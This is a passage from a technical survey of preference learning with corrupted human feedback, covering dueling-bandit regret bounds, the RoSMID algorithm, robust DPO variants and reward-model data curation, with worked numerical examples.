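If the learner also has to find out how its actions affect the task, the regret has another part that extra raters can't reduce. All M raters judge the same run, so the learner still sees only one example of those effects per round. This part is of order √(H²d³T) for H steps, d features and T rounds. With ten steps, two features and 10,000 rounds, it is about 2,800, compared with 50 from noise when there are four raters.

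C also counts some harmless disagreement as error. Suppose three of five raters always prefer the first answer, two always prefer the second, and the ideal rater picks the first answer 60% of the time. The raters' average matches the ideal exactly, but each rater is 40 or 60 percentage points away from it in every comparison, so C grows quickly. The proof begins by replacing the raters' answers with their average, so a limit on the error of the average would probably be enough. Choosing an ideal rater would still require judging whose preferences count. Shi and colleagues treat all disagreement with the ideal as imperfection, and leave raters with different but equally valid goals for later work.

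### A bias that never goes away

The shift that hid the difference between Ann and Ben was the same size every time the learner compared the two options. An error of fixed size in every round makes C proportional to T. The lower bounds then grow in proportion to T as well, so no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T. Shi and colleagues state that for regret to grow more slowly than T, the average error per round, C/T, must shrink towards zero.

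If raters make a 5-point error in every round, as in the formatting example, C is 0.05 × T. The next table uses the formula √(T/M) + C with four raters.

| Rounds | Noise, √(T/4) | Errors, C | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 500 | 0.055 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 50,000 | 0.0505 |

After only 100 rounds, the bias contributes as much as the noise. Further data removes almost all of the noise, but the average never falls below 0.05. A smaller bias takes longer to match the noise. A bias of one percentage point does so after 2,500 rounds.

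A steady error doesn't always do this much damage. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* includes simulations with ten options in which a random 20% or 40% of the answers were flipped. If C counts the flips, it equals 0.2T or 0.4T, and the guarantee gives no useful bound. All five algorithms did worse as the share of flips rose, but the paper's new algorithm still did best and tended to settle fastest. Random flips, like mild biases against a clear favourite, shrink the best option's lead without reversing it. C counts these errors the same as errors that change the winner, and a learner that sees only the answers can't tell the two kinds apart.

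Limiting the total error also doesn't help when the rater model is permanently wrong. The best Bradley–Terry fit to the X, Y, Z cycle is off by about 0.2 on each preference probability. If the learner treats that fit as the ideal rater, every comparison between two different responses adds about 0.2 to C, which reaches about 2,000 after 10,000 such comparisons. The guarantees are useful for errors that are rare or that stop. If a burst of fake votes or a new team misreading its instructions affects only 500 of a million rounds, it adds at most 500 to C. That is less than √T, which is 1,000, so the order of regret doesn't change.

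## Trading learning speed for tolerance of error

The algorithm by Di and colleagues uses the total error C to decide how far to trust each answer, but developers rarely know how much their raters err. They can instead guess an upper limit on C. If C stays within the limit, the regret bound from the previous section holds with the limit in place of C. If C exceeds it, the guaranteed bound is no better than T. With five features and a million rounds, and leaving out the effect of the link function, a limit of 1,000 gives a regret bound of about 10,000, and a limit of 100,000 gives about 505,000. The higher limit raises the bound even if the data turn out to be clean, meaning that the answers contain only the noise that the link function allows for.

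That algorithm works only if an option's value is a weighted sum of known features. When value is an unknown curve over a continuous range of options, a learner can climb the curve in small steps. It doesn't need an explicit guess at C, but its step size has much the same effect as one.

### Climbing by comparing neighbours

Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, wanted to tune a search engine from its users' clicks. An option in their problem is a complete setting of the ranking formula, so it is a point with d coordinates, one for each adjustable weight. The search engine can mix the results of two settings on one page and see whose results the user clicks. Their algorithm, dueling bandit gradient descent, starts at the centre of the allowed range and repeats these steps:

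1. The learner draws a random direction.
2. It shows its current option and a second one at distance δ in that direction. We can call δ the probe distance.
3. The rater picks one of the two.
4. If the second option wins, the learner moves its current option a distance γ in that direction. If the current option wins, it stays where it is.
5. If a probe or a move would leave the allowed range, the learner uses the nearest allowed point.

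Like Sign-SZPO, the learner never estimates a value and never uses a formula for the link function.

The learner climbs because uphill probes win more often than downhill ones. Suppose there is one dimension, value rises by 1 per unit of distance, and raters follow the logistic curve. With δ = 0.1, an uphill probe wins 52.5% of the time and a downhill probe 47.5%. Over 200 rounds, about 100 probes go each way, so the learner takes on average 52.5 steps up and 47.5 down, a net gain of 5. With δ = 1, the win rates are 73% and 27%, and the net gain is 46 steps. The drawback of a wide probe is that the learner keeps showing raters options further from its current one, even after it has found the best.

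Rater errors do more harm when probes are narrow. If raters misjudge the gap by 0.1 against the uphill option, both kinds of probe win exactly half the time at δ = 0.1, and the learner moves at random. At δ = 1, the same error only lowers the net gain from 46 steps to 42.

The step length γ limits how far any single answer can move the learner. Yue and Joachims set it to R/√T, where R is the radius of the allowed range and T is the number of rounds. Over a million rounds, each step is R/1,000, so it would take 1,000 wrong answers, all favouring the same direction, to push the learner from the centre to the edge. Halving γ doubles that number, but also doubles the number of correct answers the learner needs to reach the best option. Smaller steps protect well against a short burst of bad answers, because the learner has less ground to recover. If errors keep coming, the probe distance matters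 more, since it determines whether correct answers outweigh wrong ones.

Yue and Joachims prove that with a probe distance of order T^(−1/4), regret over T rounds in d dimensions is at most of order √d × T^(3/4) on clean data. The constants are large. With five dimensions, a radius of 10, the logistic curve and a value that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the bound exceeds the highest possible regret until about two million rounds. Learning was also slow in their 50-dimensional simulations. With the best probe distance they tried for each of five test functions, average regret per round ranged from 0.30 to 0.76, compared with about 1 for a random option.

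They then simulated search users with real queries, 367 features and ten million comparisons, and rated the rankings with a standard score that gives a perfect ranking 1. At a fixed probe distance, the average score over the whole run was 0.537 with steps of 0.001, 0.584 with steps of 0.01 and 0.568 with steps of 0.1. So steps can be too small or too large even when noise is the only source of error, though missing the best size by a factor of ten lowered the score only modestly.

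### The cost of deciding and the cost of wrong answers

Cheng and colleagues extend the analysis to raters who err. They split regret into two parts, which they call regret of decision and feedback error. The first comes from having to learn from noisy answers and would exist even if the raters made no other mistakes. The second comes from wrong answers that bend the learner's estimate of which way is uphill. For dueling bandit gradient descent, the total is at most of order

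$$\underbrace{\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\delta} + \delta T}_{\text{deciding}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{C}{\delta}}_{\text{wrong answers}}$$

leaving out constants and the number of dimensions. The first term is the cost of noise, which is worse with narrow probes. The second is the cost of showing the probes. The third grows as probes get narrower, because the same error then hides a larger part of the true difference. C here adds up shifts in the gap between two options' values, and the errors can follow any pattern.

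The table gives each term for a million rounds and two probe distances. The distance 0.03 is T^(−1/4), which balances the first two terms, and 0.25 is T^(−1/10).

| Probe distance | Noise, √T/δ | Probing, δT | Errors, C = 1,000 | Errors, C = 10,000 | Errors, C = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 316,000 | Over 1,000,000 |
| 0.25 | 4,000 | 251,000 | 4,000 | 40,000 | 398,000 |

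If the developer knew that C was 1,000, the narrow probe would be better. At 100,000, only the wide probe still has any guarantee.

Cheng and colleagues state the trade-off as a result with two halves. Let the probe distance be of order T^(−x), where x is between 0 and 1/4. The first half is an upper bound for raters who err, under which regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{d}\,\big(T^{1-x} + T^{x} C\big)$$

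The second half shows that, even on clean data, the algorithm's regret on some problem is at least of order T^(1−x), so the extra regret comes from the wide probe itself and not just from a weakness in the proof. With x = 1/4 and a million rounds, regret on clean data can be about 32,000, and the guarantee is meaningful as long as C is below about the same number. With x = 1/10, both numbers rise to about 251,000. For this algorithm, the tolerated error is always of the same order as the regret on clean data.

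### RoSMID

Cheng and colleagues' own algorithm, RoSMID, achieves a better trade-off between learning speed and tolerance of error by assuming more about value. It requires value to be strongly concave, meaning that its curve bends downwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. An option near the best one then loses very little value, roughly in proportion to the square of its distance from the best. RoSMID builds on a 2017 algorithm by Wataru Kumagai for raters whose only errors are noise, and adds a step size that gets smaller when the developer expects larger errors.

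The learner keeps a function that is flat near the centre of the allowed range and rises steeply near the edge. After every round it adds more curvature to this function. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The learner draws a random direction.
2. It shows its current option and a second one in that direction. The more curved the function is at the current option, the closer together the two are.
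3. The rater picks one.
4. The learner turns the answer into an estimate of the slope. The size of the estimate is d divided by the probe distance.
5. It takes a step with step size η, measured on the scale that the function sets.

Gradient descent keeps its probe distance fixed, but RoSMID's probes narrow as the learner approaches the best option. Each step covers roughly a fraction ηd of the distance between the two options just shown. If η is of order T^(−α)/d, where T is the number of rounds and α is the step exponent, a larger α means smaller steps. Over a million rounds, each step covers about 0.1% of that distance for α = 1/2 and 0.003% for α = 3/4.

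The computation per round grows with the cube of the number of dimensions, d, so it is trivial for five dimensions but takes about a billion operations for a thousand. The computation for gradient descent grows only in proportion to d.

A smaller η also keeps the probes wide for longer, because the learner adds curvature in proportion to η. Ignoring constants and d, the probe distance in the last of a million rounds is about 0.03 for α = 1/2 and about 0.18 for α = 3/4. A shift in a rater's judgment therefore changes the slope estimate by about 32 times the size of the shift in the first case and about six times in the second. In the proof, this is the main reason slower learning tolerates more error.

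For RoSMID, the cost of deciding is at most of order

$$\frac{\log T}{\eta} + d^2\,\eta\, T$$

The first term is the regret from moving slowly, and the second is the regret from the jitter that each noisy answer causes. With α = 1/2 the two are about equal, which gives the best regret on clean data. A wrong answer misleads the learner's slope estimate, which adds more regret the farther the learner is from the best option at the time.

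### If the learner knows how fast errors shrink

Cheng and colleagues first apply RoSMID to the shrinking errors of the previous section, which add up to order T^ρ. To match the lower bound, the learner needs to know ρ and set α to the larger of ρ and 1/2.

The proof tightens its bound on regret by repeating the same argument. A rough bound implies that the learner must spend most rounds fairly near the best option. Wrong answers do less harm there than the rough bound allowed for, which gives a better bound. Each repetition halves the distance between the bound's exponent and ρ. With ρ = 3/4 and a million rounds, the first bound is above a million and therefore useless. The next three are about 422,000, 115,000 and 60,000, and later bounds approach 32,000.

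This works because raters who improve make their smallest errors late, when errors matter most. Narrowing probes magnify a late error more than an early one, by a factor that can grow as fast as the square root of the round number. Between round 100 and round 1,000,000, that factor can grow a hundredfold. Someone trying to mislead the learner could instead save the whole error budget for the end.

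### Unknown errors of any pattern

The second trade-off result drops both assumptions, so the learner doesn't know C and the errors can come at any time. For any step exponent α from 1/2 up to, but not including, 1, regret with a total error of C is at most of order

$$d\,T^{\alpha} + \sqrt{d}\;T^{(1-\alpha)/2}\,C + d\,C$$

up to logarithmic factors. The other half is again a lower bound. On some problem with clean data, RoSMID's regret is at least of order T^α. The next table works out the upper bound for a million rounds, ignoring constants, logarithms and d. The last column is the total error at which the bound reaches T.

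| Step exponent | C = 0 | C = 1,000 | C = 10,000 | C = 100,000 | Tolerates C below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 34,000 | 327,000 | Over 1,000,000 | 32,000 |
| 3/4 | 32,000 | 38,000 | 98,000 | 694,000 | 178,000 |
| 9/10 | 251,000 | 254,000 | 281,000 | 551,000 | 501,000 |

The tolerances in the last column are T^(3/4), T^(7/8) and T^(19/20). Raising the exponent from 1/2 to 3/4 multiplies the clean regret by 32 but the tolerated error by less than 6, which is a poor trade for a developer who is fairly sure that C is small. By these formulas, the slower setting gives a smaller bound on regret only once C passes about 1,200.

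RoSMID still has a better tradeoff than gradient descent. For a clean regret of about 32,000, gradient descent tolerates a total error of about 32,000 and RoSMID tolerates 178,000. The comparison isn't quite fair, because gradient descent's guarantee also covers values that are concave but not strongly concave.

Not knowing the pattern of errors increases regret, even when the total error is the same. With a total error of 32,000, a learner that knows ρ and faces shrinking errors has a regret of about 32,000, but the second row of the table gives about 241,000. Even a learner that knew C would not close this gap with the formula above. If C is 10,000, the best exponent is about 0.78 and the largest terms in the bound are about 46,000 each, while the lower bound is 10,000. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could close the gap.

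### The simulations

Cheng and colleagues tested both algorithms with simulated raters who followed the logistic curve. The options were points in five dimensions within 10 units of the centre, and the best option was drawn at random from the edge. The researchers averaged five runs of 100,000 rounds, each with a different random seed. The errors shrank over time at rates set by ρ.

The baselines were two older methods, Sparring and Doubler. Dudík and colleagues adapted Sparring for mixtures. Doubler runs in stages of growing length. In each stage, it compares options from a fixed distribution with options that a bandit algorithm picks to beat them, and it updates the distribution between stages. Neither method has a guarantee for this setting.

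When RoSMID was given ρ, its regret appeared to grow more slowly than T^ρ for every ρ from 0.5 up to 1, in line with the theory. Cheng and colleagues also tested the algorithms without giving them ρ, using ρ = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75. RoSMID did best, Sparring came close, and Doubler did worst, perhaps because its theory covers only a linear link function.

Both algorithms were also run with two further settings to test the trade-off directly. With the first, which should tolerate total errors up to T^0.95, both kept sublinear regret (growing more slowly than T) even at ρ = 0.95. With the second, a faster setting that should tolerate errors up to T^0.9, the estimated growth rate of regret was lower than with the first at ρ = 0.5, but regret became linear at ρ = 0.95.

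These growth rates are weak evidence about the long run. The researchers estimated each one from the last 1% of the run, or 1,000 rounds, by fitting a line to the logarithm of regret against the logarithm of time. Over such a short stretch, the slope is roughly the regret per round at the end divided by the average regret per round so far. A slope below 1 therefore shows only that the learner was doing better at the end than on average, and it could still stop improving later. The simulated errors also shrank smoothly, so the experiments didn't include a rater who saves errors for the worst moment.

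### Why no learner escapes the trade-off

The lower bounds so far apply to two particular algorithms. Cheng and colleagues use an example to show that no learner can avoid them. The algebra is theirs, but the story about answers is invented for illustration.

Suppose an answer can divide its length between accuracy and clarity, with shares a₁ and a₂ that add up to at most 1. In one world, people care only about accuracy, and an answer's value is

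$$a_1 - \tfrac12\big(a_1^2 + a_2^2\big)$$

In the first world, the best answer is all accuracy. In the second world, people care about clarity as much as accuracy, which adds a₂ to the value. The best answer there is half accuracy and half clarity and is worth 0.75, while the all-accuracy answer is worth 0.5.

A rater in the second world who gives no credit for clarity responds exactly as an ideal rater in the first world would, so the learner can't tell the two worlds apart. The rater's error each time is the clarity share of the answer shown, so the total error is the sum of those shares over all the answers the learner shows.

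That total is small if the learner has low regret in the first world, because an answer with a clarity share of a₂ has a regret of at least a₂² there. Suppose the learner's regret on clean data is 1,000 over a million rounds. Its clarity shares then add up to at most √(1,000 × 1,000,000), or about 32,000. An error of that size is enough to keep the learner near the all-accuracy answer, which in the second world loses about 0.25 per round, or about 250,000 in total. If the clean regret is 32,000, the same calculation gives an error of about 178,000.

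These two figures are RoSMID's tolerances in the table, so for strongly concave values, no learner with the same clean regret can tolerate a total error of a higher order than RoSMID can. The argument also proves the lower half of the trade-off. If RoSMID with a step exponent of 3/4 had much less than T^(3/4) regret on every clean problem, a total error well below T^(7/8) would make it fail, but the upper half shows that it tolerates such an error.

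Cheng and colleagues state the example for learners that see noisy values and apply it to comparisons through a linear link function. They leave the best overall trade-off open because the example shows only how much error makes a learner fail, not how much regret a learner must have when the error is smaller.

### A stricter limit when the best option stands apart

Learners in other settings fail at much smaller errors. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that sees numerical rewards, where each option's value is a weighted sum of d features. The paper proves that if a learner's regret on clean data never exceeds R, then on some problem a total error of order R/d makes its regret grow in proportion to T. The lowest possible R is of order d√T, so a learner that is optimal on clean data must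 fail at some total error of order √T, which is about 1,000 in a million rounds.

A second example, which Cheng and colleagues use for gradient descent, shows why there is a lower limit. Option A is worth 0.25. Option B is worth 0.125 in the first world and 0.375 in the second, so A is best in the first world and B is best in the second. In the second world, a rater undervalues B by 0.25 each time it appears, which makes the second world look like the first. A learner with a clean regret of 1,000 shows B at most 8,000 times in the first world, since each showing loses at least 0.125. It behaves the same way in the second world, so the rater's total error there is at most 2,000, and the learner chooses the wrong option almost all the time.

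Here the learner has no reason to keep showing B, and while B isn't shown, the rater can hide its true value without making any errors. In the accuracy example, a good learner keeps showing answers with a little clarity in them. These answers add almost no regret, but the rater has to misjudge every one. This is why strongly concave values allow a larger tolerance, T^(3/4) instead of √T, for the same order of regret on clean data.

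He and colleagues' limit also allows a slower learner to tolerate a C above √T, and they give the example of a learner with a clean regret of T^(3/4). Their algorithm, like the one by Di and colleagues, takes a guessed limit on C. They show that it reaches the best possible tolerance for whatever clean regret the developer accepts. Di and colleagues rely on this result to argue that their method for comparisons is also optimal when C is unknown.

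Both examples can arise without bad intentions, from a rater who always undervalues clarity or one who always dislikes B. The total error stays small only because the learner treats the rater's answers as correct and stops querying.

### Errors that don't depend on the choice

These limits all count errors only on options that the learner shows. Other guarantees, like those for finite sets of options in the previous section, also count errors on options it doesn't show. One version adds up each round's largest error on any option. In the example with A and B, the rater would undervalue B by 0.25 in all million rounds, so the total is 250,000 instead of 2,000. A guarantee stated in terms of this larger total doesn't conflict with the example.

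With the larger count, a learner can sometimes manage without knowing C. One condition is that the errors are fixed before the learner makes its random choice for the round, as in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*. COBE, a general method published by Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues in 2022, converts many algorithms that need C into ones that don't. He and colleagues note that COBE would give their algorithm the same order of regret as if it knew the larger count. Much human error plausibly fits the condition, since a rater's habits exist before the learner picks a pair, but the errors of someone who studies the pair and then decides how to mislead the learner do not.

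*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) confirms the divide for errors that react to the learner's choice, in a setting where the average reward is a curve applied to a weighted sum of features. Its appendix explains that, in general, no learner can match the known-C regret for every unknown C. Overestimating C is safe but can raise the regret bound.

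Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, let the values change in every round as well. Many algorithms for changing values, including Dueling-EXP3, divide the feedback on an option by the chance of choosing it, so an error on an option with a 1% chance counts a hundredfold. An adversary can save its errors for rounds when such an option is chosen. Narrow probes magnify errors in a similar way. Di and Gu instead limit how much any one reward can count for each option. Their regret for K options is of order √(dT log K) + dC. The first term matches the best known regret without errors, and no learner can avoid the second, which comes from the errors. The learner still needs to know C in advance, and it sees rewards instead of comparisons, so the question about comparisons remains open.

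*Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (Kang, Hsieh and Lee, 2023) covers a continuous range of options. Their value doesn't have to be concave, but it must change gradually from one option to the next. The paper's algorithms achieve sublinear regret without taking C as an input, even if the adversary sees each choice before corrupting the reward, but they too need numerical rewards.

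### What the learner still takes for granted

Gradient descent and RoSMID do without a formula for the link function, a known C and any pattern in the errors. What remains is a set of assumptions about the ideal rater:

- Every option has one true value that never changes. If tastes drift, the drift counts as error.
- Value is concave, so it has a single peak. For RoSMID it must be strongly concave.
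- The link function is smooth and symmetric, and it doesn't get steeper as the gap in value grows.
- The options form a continuous range without gaps, so that a point between any two options is also an option.

The developer must also know the number of rounds, because both algorithms set their step sizes from T.

A continuous range suits options that are lists of adjustable settings, but not a choice between three finished texts, because nothing lies between them. Yue and Joachims found that not all of the assumptions are essential in practice. In their search problem, the score jumped as documents swapped places and had several peaks, but gradient descent still reached about 0.595, compared with 0.612 for a standard method that learned from relevance labels for individual documents.

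Strong concavity is the assumption that most affects the size of the guarantee. Without it, the best regret on clean data that Cheng and colleagues could cite was of order T^(3/4), so over a million rounds the guarantee for gradient descent starts from 32,000 and the one for RoSMID from 1,000. They defend the assumption by appealing to diminishing returns, which economists often model this way. It rules out cases in which two different options are both good and everything between them is worse. For example, people might like a very short summary and like a detailed one even more, but dislike anything of middling length. A learner that starts near the short summary will settle on it, because every small move towards the detailed one produces a summary people like less. Its regret then grows in proportion to T, even if the raters never make a mistake.

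## What carries over to training language models

RoSMID and gradient descent show a rater two neighbouring options and use the answer to choose the next pair. A language model developer usually starts from a fixed set of comparisons instead, where most prompts have one pair of answers and one label, and can't ask the raters about other answers. There are also far too many possible answers to list. A model that writes with 100,000 different word pieces can produce 10⁵⁰⁰ different answers of 100 pieces each.

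### Which conditions fail

| Guarantee | What it needs | What a fixed file offers |
|---|---|---|
| Counting wins finds the best Borda score | Many comparisons of each option with random opponents | One comparison for most answers |
| Dueling-EXP3 copes with changing preferences | More rounds than options | 10⁵⁰⁰ options |
| Self-play approaches an unbeaten mixture | A verdict on any pair the model produces | No verdicts on new answers, so a preference model has to guess them |
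| Sign-SZPO climbs without a link function | Fresh votes at every update on two almost identical models | No votes on either model |
| Errors add only an amount of order C to regret | Errors that become rarer as data accumulate | Shared habits, such as favouring long answers, that recur at a steady rate |
| RoSMID tolerates a large unknown C | Concave value over a continuous range | Finished texts, with nothing between them |

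Most of these problems disappear if the compared options are whole models instead of answers. A developer with ten trained versions of a chatbot can show users random pairs of them and collect thousands of votes on each, which is what the counting algorithm of Heckel and colleagues needs. Its guarantee applies to the choice among the ten versions, but not to the training that produced them.

A fixed file also limits what any method can gain, even if every label in it is right. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, consider a developer with N comparisons who lets the model drift from its starting point by a KL divergence of at most D. The average gain in true quality is then at most

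$$\sqrt{2\,\min\{D,\ \ln(1+2pN)\}}$$

standard deviations, where p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. N comparisons cover at most 2N answers, and the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies only about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. With p = 1 and no limit on drift, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of 4.5 standard deviations and a million allow 5.4.

The same limit applies when raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model acted as the rater, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. The formula assumes that every answer has a true quality that doesn't depend on the other answers, so it doesn't cover circular preferences.

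### Correcting for flipped labels

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses a fact about the last step of RLHF, which maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the penalty has strength τ, the best possible model multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e raised to r(i)/τ and rescales. Solving for the score gives

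$$r(i) = \tau \ln\frac{\pi(i)}{\pi_0(i)} + \text{constant}$$

where π₀ is the starting model and π the trained one. Any trained model therefore implies a score for every answer. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the language model until the raters' picks become as probable as possible. Suppose the starting model gives two answers the same probability, and the trained one makes the first three times as likely. With τ = 1, the score gap is ln 3, so the model predicts that raters prefer the first answer 75% of the time. DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry model as much as a reward model does.

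Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, add one assumption about errors, that every label flips independently with the same known probability ε. Let g be the score gap in favour of the labelled winner and L(g) the usual penalty. Their method, rDPO, replaces L(g) with

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(g) - \varepsilon\,L(-g)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If raters prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time and 10% of the labels flip, about 66 of 100 labels favour A. The corrected loss counts each label as 1.125 votes for the answer it favours and −0.125 votes for the other. A gets 66 × 1.125 − 34 × 0.125 = 70 votes, so on average the correction removes the effect of the flips.

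The correction amplifies the remaining noise, so with a flip rate of ε the learner needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as with clean labels. This is 1.6 times as many for a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many for 40%. The developer also has to guess the flip rate. If the labels are clean and the developer assumes 10%, the correction turns a true preference rate of 70% into 75%.

A pair with only one label also has no opposing label to offset a wrong one, so the loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap between the two responses' scores. The proof avoids this by limiting the size of the model's parameters. In practice, the developer has to rely on the network treating similar prompts alike, so that labels on one prompt offset flipped labels on another.

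In one test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 large, a small older language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They used a sentiment classifier in place of human raters and flipped 40% of its 10,000 labels at random. Training on clean labels scored 0.99. With the flipped labels, rDPO also scored 0.99, while ordinary DPO scored 0.88. Label smoothing, a common remedy that keeps the model from becoming too sure of any label, scored 0.83. rDPO assumes this kind of random flipping, so the test shows only that the correction works when its assumption holds.

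The true flip rate in Anthropic's public data set of helpful and harmless answers is unknown. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried four assumed rates from 10% to 40%, and 10% worked best. That doesn't establish that 10% of the labels are wrong, because the corrected loss also pushes the model harder in general.

### Dropping or excusing suspicious labels

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) allows any pattern of errors, as long as they affect at most a known share ε of the comparisons. An adversary may choose the errors after seeing the whole dataset, and may change the answers as well as the labels. The method fits scores to the data, keeps the share 1 − ε of comparisons that are most probable under these scores, refits the scores to those comparisons, and repeats until the fit stops improving.

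Trimming also removes honest labels. Suppose the data are clean and raters pick the better answer 73% of the time. The least probable 10% of labels are then all honest choices of the worse answer. Dropping them raises the better answer's share to 81% and the fitted score gap from 1 to about 1.5.

The guarantee depends on how well the comparison data covers the possible differences between answers. For H steps, d features, and a fraction ε of bad comparisons, the final policy's loss is on the order of H³√d × ε under the strongest coverage condition and H²d^(3/2)√ε under a weaker one. More data doesn't remove this loss. The proof also assumes the logistic curve and rewards that are weighted sums of known features. In the paper's setup, a policy can lose at most about H√d, so the guarantee under the weaker condition is informative only if ε is below 1/(Hd)², leaving out constants. With one step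 and 4,000 features, about the width of the last layer in a model with seven billion parameters, fewer than one comparison in 16 million could be bad.

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give every label its own error, δ, which shifts the score gap before the rater picks. Cheng and colleagues describe errors with the same kind of shift. In Bukharin and Hong's method, the learner estimates each shift along with the scores, with a penalty of λ times the shift's size, so most shifts stay at zero. If the labelled winner already leads by more than ln(1/λ − 1), the best shift is zero. Otherwise, the best shift is the amount needed to raise the lead to that threshold. Calculating it takes one line of arithmetic per label, which adds almost no computation to training.

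This limits how much one label can influence the scores. The next table gives the strength of that influence under each method, depending on the probability the model had already assigned to the label.

| Method | Model gave the label 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fitting or DPO | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| rDPO, ε = 10% | 1.03 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 10% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
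| One shift per label, λ = 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Trimming that drops labels below 20% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

rDPO strengthens surprising labels, whereas the other methods weaken or ignore them. Strengthening works if the flips are random, because the exaggerated errors cancel. Weakening works if wrong labels are rare and look odd, but it also silences raters with an unusual and honest view. No method in the table helps with a bias that most raters share, because a label that follows the crowd doesn't surprise the model.

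Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error of the scores is at most of order (s + m)/n, where n is the number of comparisons, s the number of bad labels and m the number of separate scores. Bad labels do little harm while s is smaller than m. But a dataset of n prompts with one pair each has 2n answers to score, so m/n stays at 2 and the bound doesn't shrink as n grows. They say the result extends to scores that depend smoothly on the text. Such scores let comparisons on one prompt inform the scores on another, which is necessary when each prompt has only one pair.

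*Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) deals with missing comparisons instead of wrong ones. The method keeps the Bradley–Terry model and lowers each answer's score by an amount that grows with its uncertainty, so the model avoids answers that raters rarely compared. In a small grid world, this raised the average return from 0.570 to 0.609 and cut safety violations by 73%. If a prompt has just two answers and one comparison, both scores drop by the same amount, so the method has no effect. In the language-model test, which used a different measure of ambiguity, the model's accuracy at predicting preferences stayed at 58%.

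### Reducing the luck of the draw

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, address the case where no scores can reproduce the raters' preferences. They first train a more flexible preference model, which can represent cycles, and then use it to steady the training of an ordinary model that can't. The loss has three parts:

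$$\text{loss on the labels} - \text{predicted loss on the same pairs} + \text{predicted loss on fresh pairs}$$

The flexible model supplies the predictions, and the starting model generates the fresh pairs. These pairs need no human labels, so the developer can make as many as computing time allows. If the labelled pairs happen to include too many of one kind, the last two parts correct for it. Their averages cancel only if the developer knows which model wrote the labelled answers.

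Ye and colleagues prove that the new estimate varies less from sample to sample than the ordinary one, provided the flexible model is accurate and the data are plentiful. If the assumed rater model is wrong, both estimates still approach the closest Bradley–Terry fit, so the method reduces the error from a limited sample but not from a wrong model. If the rater model is right, the new estimate approaches the true scores as long as either the starting model or the flexible model is right.

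The next table compares the four methods that have a guarantee against wrong labels or a wrong rater model. Three of them still model the rater's errors or limit them with a number the developer must supply.

| Method | What it assumes about errors | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Chowdhury and colleagues | Models them: every label flips at one known rate | Llama 2 7B beat the reference answers more often after training, by 51% with rDPO and 46% with DPO |
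| Mandal and colleagues | Limits them: a known share of comparisons is bad, and the rest follow the logistic curve | A proven limit on the loss |
| Bukharin and colleagues | Models them: each label has its own shift, and few shifts differ from zero | Beat the standard method on three simulated robots under three kinds of error, and beat DPO in dialogue and summaries |
| Ye and colleagues | No model of the errors, but the starting model must be known | On dialogue, an AI judge preferred its answers to DPO's 78–81% of the time and to rDPO's 59–72% |

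AI judges decided all the language-model comparisons in the table. The advantage of Ye and colleagues' method also shrank on a summarization data set where the available starting model differed from the one that wrote the labelled answers.

### Better labels instead of better losses

Label quality can matter more than quantity. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, kept the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and improved the data. They collected 40 million comparisons from public data sets, over 99% of which include text written by language models, and then selected from them in stages:

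1. People checked a small set of comparisons under strict rules, using search engines and AI tools but making the final judgment themselves.
2. Language models labelled more comparisons, with similar human-checked examples in front of them.
3. The team trained a reward model on these labels, tested it on the human-checked set, and looked for new comparisons similar to the ones it got wrong. They repeated steps 2 and 3 for eight rounds, which gave about a million comparisons.
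4. For the remaining tens of millions, they relied on agreement between reward models and AI judges, without further human work. One of those reward models had learned only from human-checked labels.

The team kept 26 million comparisons and trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model on them. It averaged 85.8% on seven public tests, against 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which was nearly nine times as large. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to the team's small starting data set didn't improve results. Reversing some of the rejected labels and adding them back raised the average from 85.8% to 88.6%, which suggests that many were wrong in a consistent direction.

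Liu and colleagues also measured how much human checking added in a single round, starting from a reward model that averaged 71.0. Checking raised the average by 0.4 points when people saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they also saw notes on the task and its criteria, and by 3.2 points when they could use search engines and other tools. Labels from language models alone added 0.1 points.

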